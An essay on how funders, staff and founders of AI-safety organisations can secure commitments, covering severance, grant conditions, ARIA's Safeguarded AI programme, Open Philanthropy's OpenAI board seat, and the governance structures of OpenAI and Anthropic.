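People who join a charity because its leaders are worried about AI risk often accept lower pay. Suppose a researcher takes $150,000 a year there instead of $400,000 at an AI company. If the director loses interest in her subject after three years, she has given up $750,000. The charity doesn't owe her that money, because she spent those years on work she thought worthwhile. But it does owe her early notice, a chance to be heard before it settles the new plan, and enough money to live on while she looks for another job. If it treated her willingness to accept low pay as proof of commitment when it hired her, it can't reasonably dismiss the lost income as her own affair later.

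She should also get more severance than somebody whose own views have changed, because in her case the employer departed from the shared understanding. Six months' pay would cost $75,000, and a charity with ten such staff would need $750,000 to offer it to everyone at once. Few charities hold that much in reserve for closure, so a charity might promise three months to all staff and six to those who moved or turned down another job offer to join. The severance should not depend on a promise not to criticise the charity.

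At an AI company, severance on this scale would hardly matter to someone with $2.5 million of unvested equity. The company could help more by letting researchers continue vesting for a year if they leave because of a major change. That would be worth $1 million to the researcher with the $4 million grant. Almost anyone leaving for another reason, such as boredom, could claim to be leaving over the mission, so the company should specify in advance which changes qualify, such as disbanding a safety team or missing a published commitment. It should also buy back departing researchers' equity at a fair price if they ask, because a critic who still owns a large stake loses money if people act on the criticism.

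Markov's complaint suggests why staff might want such terms in writing. He told the court he had come to see OpenAI's charter as a smokescreen for attracting idealistic people. Whether or not the leaders intended this, applicants can't easily tell a sincere mission from a recruiting device. A company that would have to pay for abandoning its mission has more reason to state one it intends to keep.

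Money for leaving does little for staff who want to stay and change the decision. They need a way to take their disagreement to someone inside the organisation who can overrule the leaders. Leike had argued with OpenAI's leaders for some time before he resigned, so they must have known what he thought, and another form or meeting with the personnel department would have achieved nothing. It might have helped if his team had been able to appeal refused requests for chips to independent directors, who had to answer within a month, especially if OpenAI had pledged a specific number of chips per quarter. The directors might still have sided with Altman, but the team would have learned much sooner whether it would get the chips.

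## What can funders reasonably ask for before they give?

Funders can ask an organisation to put its promises in writing before they give money, just as staff can before they take a job. In the Epoch dispute, one commenter thought worried funders were partly responsible for seeking assurances, and added that they might have done so privately. Another concluded that a funder should look at everything an organisation does as well as its proposal.

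Individual donors can easily miss even public information. Michael Dickens wrote on LessWrong that he had thought Epoch existed to reduce existential risk, and had learned only that week that it didn't, although Epoch had been explicit about it. He called its openness noble, and guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three only pretend to care about existential risk. He gave no data for that ratio, but he was right to worry, because asking organisations what they believe is less useful when they answer dishonestly.

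Some individual donors ask for assurances before they give. A participant in Dickens's thread could imagine giving to Epoch, but only with "a lot of assurances on which projects it would go to". Elsewhere on LessWrong, a would-be donor told one organisation that they would have wired it "300-400K today" if they hadn't feared that AI safety was a front for funding capabilities work. They doubted that anyone could persuade them, but thought other donors might appreciate some reassurance. Dickens wrote on Manifund that Mikhail Samin, who was planning to test which messages about AI risk are most effective, had shown him his plans for the results but asked him not to publish those plans. Other donors therefore had to trust Dickens's judgement that the plans were reasonable.

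### Statements of views and notice of change

The mildest thing a funder can request is a statement of the leaders' current views. Before the funder decides whether to give, the leaders write a page or two on which dangers from AI worry them, whether they want AI development to go faster or slower, and what work they would refuse. A single probability isn't enough, because a donor would have learned less from Sevilla's 15% than from his opinion that faster development was good on balance.

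Applicants may write whatever they think the funder wants to read, and even an honest statement of their views goes out of date. The statement should therefore describe what the leaders think on the day they sign it, without promising that their views won't change. Funders should also record where they disagree with the applicant. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains a grant of $30 million, does this well. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's leaders shared its values, but it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but it wouldn't be surprised if new ones arose. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so both sides knew what the funder was assuming.

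Funders can ask for a notice clause, in which the grantee promises to tell them, perhaps within 30 days, if something important to the grant changes. The hard part is deciding which changes should count. If the clause covers any large fall in the director's estimate of AI risk, the director has to monitor his own opinions on the funder's behalf. It is better to list decisions, such as dropping a research programme that the application described, taking money from an AI company, or keeping on a senior employee who is planning a start-up.

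The grantee has to judge first whether the notice clause applies, because the funder doesn't yet know that anything has happened. A director who fears losing the grant can avoid giving notice by deciding that the change wasn't important. The agreement should therefore say that giving notice doesn't end the grant, and allow the two sides about 60 days to discuss what to do.

### Restricting the money to a project

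A funder can restrict a grant to named work, which is what the donor who wanted assurances from Epoch had in mind. Spending the grant on anything else breaks the restriction. The grantee's accountants are the first to judge whether this has happened, followed by the funder when it reads their reports. A court can judge it only if the law lets someone sue.

The main weakness of restricted gifts is that money is interchangeable. Suppose a group has $1 million of unrestricted money and plans to spend half of it on testing models for dangerous abilities. A donor gives another $500,000 for those tests alone. The group can spend the gift on the tests and move $500,000 of its own money to a project the donor dislikes, without breaking any rule. A restriction changes what the group does only if the group wouldn't otherwise have done the work.

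Restrictions can also prevent good changes of plan, because researchers often can't know in advance which questions will matter. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018 to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk. Anders Sandberg, who worked there, wrote that this "generous and unrestricted funding" let researchers expand their work wherever they thought it would make the most difference. Open Philanthropy also gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, $3.75 million over three years on similar terms (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*).

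A funder can preserve much of the researchers' freedom by forbidding a few activities instead of prescribing projects. For example, it might bar a group from using the grant to make training data or simulated workplaces for sale to AI companies. The grant could still free up the group's other money for that work, which weakens this rule too, but the researchers can still follow the evidence.

### Paying in tranches

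A funder can also promise a total and pay it in tranches, each after a date, a review or a condition. The funder usually judges whether the grantee has met the condition, so it has much more control than it would after paying everything upfront. Jason, who raised the question of refunds in the Epoch dispute, connected this to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which left many grantees short of money. People afterwards discussed giving organisations longer runways, and pointed out that short grants make planning hard and give funders a lot of power. Jason accepted this, but thought an AI organisation was more likely to drift during a long grant than one doing steadier work, such as fighting malaria.

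Suppose a foundation grants a research group $3 million for three years, and the group spends $1 million a year. At the end of each year there is a 10% chance that its leaders stop believing in the purpose of the grant. If the foundation pays everything upfront, there is a 10% chance that the group spends its second million after a change of view, and a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that it spends its third million after one. The expected sum spent after a change is therefore:

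0.10 × $1 million + 0.19 × $1 million = $0.29 million

If the foundation instead pays $1 million at the start of each year and stops as soon as the leaders change their minds, the expected sum is zero.

That comparison makes tranches look better than they are, because it treats money spent after a change as wasted. If the group continues the promised research three-quarters as well as before, the foundation's expected loss from paying upfront is only $72,500. The comparison also assumes that the foundation hears about the change. Staff may avoid an honest conversation if they know it could lead to everyone losing their jobs. If they hide half of all changes until the grant ends, the expected sum under annual tranches rises from zero to $145,000, and the foundation can no longer fully trust the group's reports.

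Insecure jobs cost money as well. If salaries make up $700,000 of the group's annual budget, and staff want 10% more to accept jobs with only a year's guaranteed funding, the extra pay comes to $210,000 over three years. That is most of the $290,000 that tranches save when nobody hides anything, and more than the $145,000 they save when staff hide half of all changes.

These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour tranches. With a 30% chance of a change each year, the expected sum under upfront payment rises to $0.81 million. But a foundation can get most of the benefit of tranches with less harm to staff if it pays annually and guarantees six months' money when it stops because of a change. There is a 19% chance that it has to pay this $500,000, so the expected cost is $95,000. Staff get time to finish a paper and look for work. The guarantee is shorter than the year that a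 major funder should give when it changes its own mind, because here the grantee has departed from the plan.

The foundation should also keep paying if the leaders' opinions change but the group still does the promised work to a good standard.

### When a named person leaves

Funders often back a particular person, especially in a small group. A key-person clause names that person and lets the funder pause the next payment if they leave or move to other work. A resignation is easy to verify, so nobody has to judge anyone's sincerity. The funder then decides whether it trusts the successor.

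The clause doesn't help if a director changes his mind and stays. It can also give him power over his board, because he can threaten to resign and put the grant at risk. To limit this, the funder and the organisation could agree that the board will have 90 days to propose a replacement and that the grant won't automatically move with the person who left. A clause naming Tamay Besiroglu would have entitled Epoch's funders to a conversation when he left for Mechanize, but it couldn't have stopped him leaving.

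Venture investors try to make leaving expensive for founders, whose shares typically vest over about four years. Even so, Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* describes AI founders who leave soon after raising huge sums. Lilian Weng, for example, stepped down from Thinking Machines a year after it raised $2 billion, and rejoined OpenAI. Axios had suggested in October 2025 that investors write stricter retention terms into their deals, but they didn't. Founders instead gained more chances to sell some of their shares early, which gives them less reason to stay.

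A charity has no shares to withhold, so its funders have even less chance than investors of keeping a founder who wants to leave. They also have less reason to try. An investor wants the founder's labour whether or not she still believes in the company's mission, but someone who funds a campaign against dangerous AI may be glad to see a director go once he has lost interest in the danger. Early notice is more useful to such a funder than keeping the director.

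### Getting unspent money back

Refunds and regrants are much easier to arrange if the grant agreement already provides for them. The agreement might require a group that closes or abandons the funded programme to return the remaining money or pass it to another organisation doing similar work. US tax law requires private foundations to get a similar written promise when they fund an organisation that isn't a public charity, such as a company. The recipient must agree to repay any money it doesn't spend on the grant's purpose, and the foundation must collect regular reports.

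The funder and the organisation are likely to disagree about whether a programme has been abandoned or adapted, so they should agree in advance on an independent person to decide. They should also define "unspent" money as what remains after the organisation has paid staff their notice and severance. The agreement can name a second-choice organisation to receive any regrant, or an independent person to choose one.

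Grant money can go unspent for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Sandberg wrote that the Future of Humanity Institute never spent a large part of its £13.3 million grant, because its faculty at Oxford had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. A clause that reclaimed any balance after a fixed date would have penalised the researchers for delays they didn't cause. It would also encourage other groups to spend quickly as the date approached, so the trigger for reclaiming money should be a change in the work.

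### ARIA's conditions for Safeguarded AI

Some funders worry more about what happens to the results than about the money. They can require the grantee to get consent before selling its results, licensing them exclusively to one company or transferring them to a spin-off. The funder or an independent committee judges each proposed deal. Such limits can't cover published findings or what staff have learned. They may also block useful deals years later, when nobody at the funder remembers why they were imposed.

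The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science, tried to settle these matters before giving any money. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. It planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part. ARIA's *Request for EOI TA2* (2024), an early invitation to interested groups, made the money conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms". In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals that April, ARIA explained that people could misuse the technology if the research succeeded, so it would choose a winner partly on governance and security.

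Some conditions were firm. For-profit companies and universities couldn't host the work, though they could create a separate non-profit with its own board. That board's sole mission had to be to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. Applicants also had to show that, if they won, other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million, a fifth of ARIA's award. This money would have given the new organisation a little independence from ARIA, but the requirement made it harder for founders without rich contacts to apply.

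ARIA asked applicants open questions about other matters, because it didn't claim to know the best structure. It asked how they would make features such as non-profit status "as far as possible, immutable", and how they would choose and replace board members. It also asked how they would stop intellectual property from leaving the organisation through restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. When ARIA opened the main competition in June, it allowed up to 40 pages for the organisational questions and 10 for the technical ones. Open questions may produce better answers than a standard clause, since applicants know how they intend to work. But they also favour applicants who write well about governance, whether or not they would govern well.

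ARIA sensibly limited its risk by committing money in stages. It set aside £1 million so that up to five teams could spend three and a half months developing full proposals, and it reserved the right not to award the £18 million at all. The winner would have reported every quarter and worked towards technical milestones it had proposed itself.

The funder, ARIA, cancelled the competition without choosing a winner because its view of AI progress had changed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. Many of the abilities that the new organisation would have developed now seemed likely to arrive without it. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner, and one of them replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA's chief executive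 agreed to do so.

Dalrymple still believed in the programme's aim, so this was a change of strategy, which funders complain about when grantees do it. ARIA broke no promise, because it had said it might fund nobody. But some applicants had presumably designed boards and asked other funders for pledges, and the cancellation wasted much of that effort. A funder that wants grantees to disclose doubts promptly should disclose its own just as promptly. It could also pay serious applicants' reasonable costs if it cancels a competition for reasons unrelated to their proposals.

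ARIA's conditions never governed a working organisation, so there is no evidence of whether they would have held. The programme has since moved towards security software with machine-checked proofs, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a later call that welcomed plans to spread the work through spin-outs. This is nearly the opposite of the earlier concern about spin-offs, but both positions make sense because software that protects a power grid should spread widely, while an organisation developing powerful AI may need to keep control of that AI. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and ARIA has named Nora Ammann as his successor. If a group had accepted the £18 million because it trusted his judgement, it might have wanted its own key-person clause.

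### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

A board seat gives a funder information and a vote for as long as its representative stays on the board. The representative doesn't have to wait for a particular event to use them, and can object to a plan before the organisation carries it out. But a charity's directors owe loyalty to the charity, so the representative can't simply do what the funder wants.

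The best-known example in AI is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant and partnership. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the funded work. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

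The funder planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. It would then ask whether OpenAI seemed to be a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether the funder's own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one. These were good questions, but a funder in a friendly partnership would find the second very hard to answer.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else in return for the seat, which was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy defended the size by arguing that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. That forecast has held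 up well, but it doesn't answer Hoffman, because an endorsement matters more, for good or ill, if the organisation becomes powerful.

After Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI listed four directors, and Karnofsky was the only one who hadn't co-founded it. He was still a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019. No public record shows that he changed a particular decision. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who had reviewed old messages and talked to Karnofsky said that he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns". The same person pointed out that it is hard to prove what any one director achieved. That is true of most boards, so a funder shouldn't expect clear evidence that a seat was worth the money.

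Participants also disagreed about whether the grant had sped OpenAI up. The person who had talked to Karnofsky thought that without it OpenAI would still have existed, and would probably have raised its next round and created the for-profit sooner. Another compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an extremely impressive model. $30 million would then give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success, but would add almost nothing for one that could already afford a thousand draws. The first participant replied that OpenAI's original funders had pledged up to $1 billion. But Musk stopped his quarterly payments in 2017, so OpenAI couldn't rely on every pledge, and the grant may have mattered more than the first participant implied.

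Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board also depended on his personal relationships. In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, one of them her brother Dario. The siblings later helped found Anthropic, a competitor, and Karnofsky gave up the seat because of the potential conflict of interest. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber dates the change to October or November 2021, when OpenAI replaced his name with Helen Toner's on its website. Toner had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her. Forum users who later discussed the seat believed Open Philanthropy had no formal right to it after he left.

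Toner was one of the directors who removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He soon returned, and she resigned (Hetzner, 2024). The boldest action by anyone connected with the seat came years after the grant ended, and it failed. One LessWrong commenter thought the grant was reasonable but that the mistake was not fighting harder to keep the seat. A funder that wants lasting influence should at least make sure the agreement states how long its right to a seat will last, who chooses the next director, and what happens if the director has a conflict of interest.

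### Funders' power over grantees' opinions

All of these terms become more dangerous when the grantee has no other funder to turn to. Some AI safety groups depend so heavily on Coefficient Giving that losing its support over an opinion could force them to close. A funder with that much power can influence what people say even if the contract doesn't restrict it.

In 2024 Oliver Habryka, whose own organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's support, claimed on LessWrong that its grantees had to avoid saying anything strange or controversial. He said Open Philanthropy would never tell them so directly, but would give less money to those who didn't work this out. He also thought it wouldn't fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Others disputed parts of this. One pointed to the Horizon Fellowship, an Open Philanthropy grantee that places people in both Democratic and Republican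 offices in Congress. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy would fund bipartisan work, but would probably drop such a group faster over a scandal on the right than over one on the left.

Much of Habryka's evidence came from private conversations, so outsiders can't check it. But he described incentives that would exist even if every grantmaker were fair, because grantees have to guess what their main funder dislikes, and cautious ones will assume it dislikes more than it does. Dickens, who had started the discussion by criticising Open Philanthropy, stayed off LessWrong for three days because he feared people would be angry with him, and somebody whose salary depended on Open Philanthropy would have had more to fear.

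This pressure can also push people to sound less worried about AI. Another commenter claimed to have seen Open Philanthropy try to restrain people who wanted to explain the risk bluntly to policymakers, apparently because it thought they lacked experience. The commenter conceded that some of this restraint may have prevented harm. A clause about grantees' opinions could therefore silence people who are more worried than the funder as well as people who are less worried.

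A funder may reasonably consider an applicant's opinions when deciding whether to make a grant. Once it has promised the money, it should judge the grantee by its work. It should also tell grantees in writing which opinions or associations would prevent a renewal, even if the list is embarrassing, so that they don't have to guess. Such a list would also have shown grantees exactly what changed when Good Ventures later became more open to right-of-centre policy work.

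### Which terms suit which organisation?

| Term | Research group | Advocacy group | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of views | From leaders | From leaders and spokespeople | From founders |
| Notice of change | Changes to the research programme | Changes to the public position | Changes to products, ownership or safety commitments |
| Project restriction | A few forbidden activities | The campaign's general aim | The funded project |
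| Tranches | Yearly, with six months guaranteed | Yearly, with six months guaranteed | After technical or safety milestones |
| Key-person clause | Small groups only | If one person leads the campaign | For founders and the head of safety |
| Return or regrant | After staff costs | After staff costs | Repayment of misused money |
| Limits on results | Dangerous or confidential results | Rarely needed | Usually needed |
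| Board seat | Rarely | Rarely | For a large grant |

A funder of research should never make payment depend on a conclusion. Nobody should believe a group's finding that a danger is large if the group would have lost its grant for finding that the danger was small. The funder can still insist that the group studies the agreed subject, publishes its methods and doesn't use the money to build products for AI companies. Funders usually shouldn't take a seat on an evaluator's board, since companies the evaluator criticises could claim that the funder decided its findings.

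Donors to a campaign are paying for a position, so they can ask for more. A funder can fairly stop paying a group founded to slow AI down if the group starts lobbying for faster development. But the funder shouldn't vet individual speeches, because campaigners need to respond to events, and legislators would rightly stop treating them as independent. US tax law also penalises private foundations that earmark money for lobbying, so a foundation can support a group's general work on AI safety but can't safely pay it to get a particular bill passed.

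Funders should set the strictest terms for companies, because a company's investors may want the opposite of what a donor wants and have more money to press for it. Suppose a foundation gives a start-up $2 million to build a tool that detects deception in AI models. Without a limit on licensing, the start-up could sell exclusive rights to one AI company, and other developers would lose access to a safety tool the foundation had paid for. The foundation should insist that the tool stays available to all developers on fair terms, and that any buyer of the start-up accepts the same duty. If the founders refuse, the foundation can offer the money to a university or a non-profit instead.

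## Can founders bind an organisation to its original purpose?

A condition on a grant lasts only as long as the grant. Founders who want a purpose to outlast their funding and leadership need a mission lock, a legal or governance device that makes the purpose hard for later leaders to change. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built elaborate ones. Smaller organisations can learn from them, because every lock needs somebody who can undo it, and that person may be someone the founders wanted to restrain.

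### The main kinds of lock

| Lock | Who holds the power | What they can block | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Usually the board | Work outside the stated purpose | The board amends it, sometimes with another body's consent |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's directors | Almost anything, by replacing the company's directors | The nonprofit gives up control, if the attorney general doesn't object |
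| Public benefit corporation | The company's directors | Shareholders' demands to put profit first | Shareholders vote to become an ordinary company |
| Special share | Whoever holds the share | A list of decisions, such as a sale | The holder agrees, or the share lapses |
| Purpose trust | The trustees | Whatever the trust's shares let them block | The people named in the trust agreement change or end it |
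| Closing clause | Whoever judges the trigger | Further spending once the trigger occurs | The board deletes the clause beforehand |

A charter can be a legal document, such as a charity's articles of incorporation, or a published statement of principles, which usually has no legal force. Either is weak if the board can rewrite it alone. A charity can strengthen its articles by requiring a second body, such as another charity, to agree to any change of purpose.

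Under nonprofit control, a charity appoints the directors of a company. If the charity's own directors hold no shares in the company, they can turn down profitable work without losing money themselves. But they depend on the company's staff to keep it running and on its managers for most of what they know about it.

A public benefit corporation mainly protects directors who believe in the mission from shareholders who don't. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gave the sale of Twitter as an example. Twitter's directors would have had a duty to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was so high, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

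This form offers much less protection against directors who lose interest in the mission. HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* explains that a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report on its mission only every other year, and only to its shareholders. Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the wrong balance, but the members of the public the mission is meant to help can't. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also turn the company back into an ordinary one.

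Special shares and purpose trusts give an outside body the power to protect an organisation's purpose. In 2018 the search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, gave a foundation a share with a veto so that nobody could sell the company or take out its profits. A purpose trust serves an aim rather than particular beneficiaries. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all its voting shares into one in 2022.

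Founders can also write a clause that closes the organisation, or gives its assets away, if a stated event occurs. The Gates Foundation plans to close at the end of 2045, and a date is easy to verify, whereas it would be very hard to verify that an organisation's leaders had stopped caring about AI risk. A research charity could provide that if it ever sells training data to an AI company, whatever remains after it has paid its staff goes to a named university. It would have to give the university or someone else a say over amendments, since the board could otherwise delete the clause before the sale. Even then the clause is crude, because it could close a group of thirty people over one contract.

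### OpenAI's charter and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI published its charter, a statement of principles, in April 2018. In it, OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

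In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and no outsider could enforce the promise. It has never announced that any rival met these conditions. It's hard to imagine its leaders saying that Anthropic had, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with them.

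OpenAI's nonprofit board, by contrast, had legal power over the company. On 17 November 2023 four of its six members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

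The employees had several motives. Many admired Altman, and the board had given them no reason they could assess. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The staff had no formal veto, but the company was worth little without them.

The episode was more complicated than the common description of a safety-minded board failing to stop a reckless company. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Both accounts could be true, because directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about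 safety can't do their job, even if no particular product alarms them. The crisis therefore doesn't show whether the board could have stopped the release of a dangerous model, only that it couldn't make the dismissal of a popular chief executive last.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, argue that people with the power to overrule investors for the sake of a mission may end up harming the mission too. Their first example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts, lawsuits and state divestments followed. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories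 it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried thinks OpenAI's directors failed in the same way, because Altman stayed while the board members and many of the researchers most concerned about safety left. He may be right, but some of those researchers might have left anyway over computing power or the company's priorities. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and the third is Anthropic, whose arrangement nobody has tested. The evidence better supports the narrower lesson that before guardians dismiss a chief executive, they need reasons they can give to the staff and a successor the staff will accept.

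OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors after the 2025 restructuring. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to block a risky plan they had approved there, they would have to overrule themselves. Fried told Gioino that he doesn't consider the current directors any more constrained than those of 2023. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the restructuring terms if they got in the way of selling shares to the public.

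### What Anthropic's early supporters understood

Anthropic's founders said publicly that they would be cautious about competing. In a 2022 interview, Dario Amodei argued that the company had to build models close to the state of the art because some safety problems can't be studied in weaker ones. But he thought it shouldn't race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations or add to the hype.

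Some supporters recalled something firmer from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, said he had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not launch a model that meaningfully advanced the frontier. After talking to Amodei in late 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen similarly thought Anthropic would build the strongest models for research but release only its second-best, and would wait for competitors to move first.

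Recruits could reasonably have expected restraint too. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It added that it generally didn't publish capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress. Prominent people in AI safety were encouraging engineers to apply. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, thought it plausible, though unclear, that having investors who shared the founders' worries had helped with the first hires.

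In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version outperformed its competitors on most common benchmarks. Several people on LessWrong complained that this broke the earlier understanding. Anthropic had never published a promise to stay behind the frontier, though, and in a 2023 pitch it had told investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

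Amodei calls Anthropic's approach a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He wants to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that AI companies compete on safety. The strategy is coherent but hard to combine with staying behind, and it has taken Anthropic a long way from the position in the 2022 interview. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's 2026 prospectus as a plan to have AI improve itself and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

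If Moskovitz's memory is accurate, he had at least an understanding with Amodei, who must have known why it mattered to Moskovitz. But the word "meaningfully" was vague, and a wealthy investor could have asked for a written term. A young engineer who chose Anthropic over a better-paid job because it wouldn't race had no such bargaining power. Anthropic owed its staff a plain statement that the plan had changed, and it doesn't seem to have made one before it released Claude 3.

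### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has put much more of the protection for its mission into legal form. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust with five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement insulates the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, and it now elects four of seven.

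The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. Anthropic has to warn them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else among them. But the trustees can't veto a model's release or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They have to act through the directors they elect, who might disagree with them.

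The original terms offered three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board, with the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees. On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust called this last route a failsafe and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated the same route as a reason to doubt that the trust had real power. Fried liked this route because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid extreme decisions. But the same caution may also keep trustees from stopping a dangerous release that investors want.

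Anthropic changed the balance of power shortly before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The first draft of its prospectus left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft gave the seven co-founders a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, however many shares the company issues. The founders keep this power even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). They can use it to elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

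Ending the trust now takes the consent of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR. thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. NPR and thezvi may be describing the same vote, since Anthropic has also created special shares that let employees vote on certain matters. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests.

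The trust chooses four directors and the founders choose three, so the trust's directors should be able to delay a model's release even if the founders' directors all want to go ahead. But a committee that the founders control can help to overrule one of the trust's appointments, as Fried pointed out in DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, so the trust may be able to count on only three directors. He thought the changes had "watered down" the trust without fundamentally altering how Anthropic is governed.

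The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In early October 2026, one of its four board seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors on each side. loops found that the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided any vote that split evenly. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

Anthropic's founders and employees also have a lot of money to lose from caution. NPR reports that each founder's stake is worth over $20 billion and the employees' combined equity an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the selfish motive, but someone who plans to fund charities with their shares still wants the price to rise.

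The trustees' experience is more of a worry than their own interests. The four serving in October 2026 were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi thought the group looked well suited to governance but not to AI safety. If the company's engineers say a model is safe, the trustees may struggle to judge whether that is true.

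The trust should gain power as the founders leave. Their special share and the employees' special votes both lapse once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder. So Anthropic's founders have restrained their investors and successors quite tightly, but themselves much less. If all seven stopped worrying about AI risk, the trustees could resist only while the other voters declined to help the founders remove them.

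### The pledge to pause

Anthropic made a different kind of commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more capable, and Anthropic said it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for its safety work and regular reports on risk.

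Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones gain ground and the world may be no safer. It also thought a single company couldn't achieve some of the old policy's strongest safeguards without help from governments.

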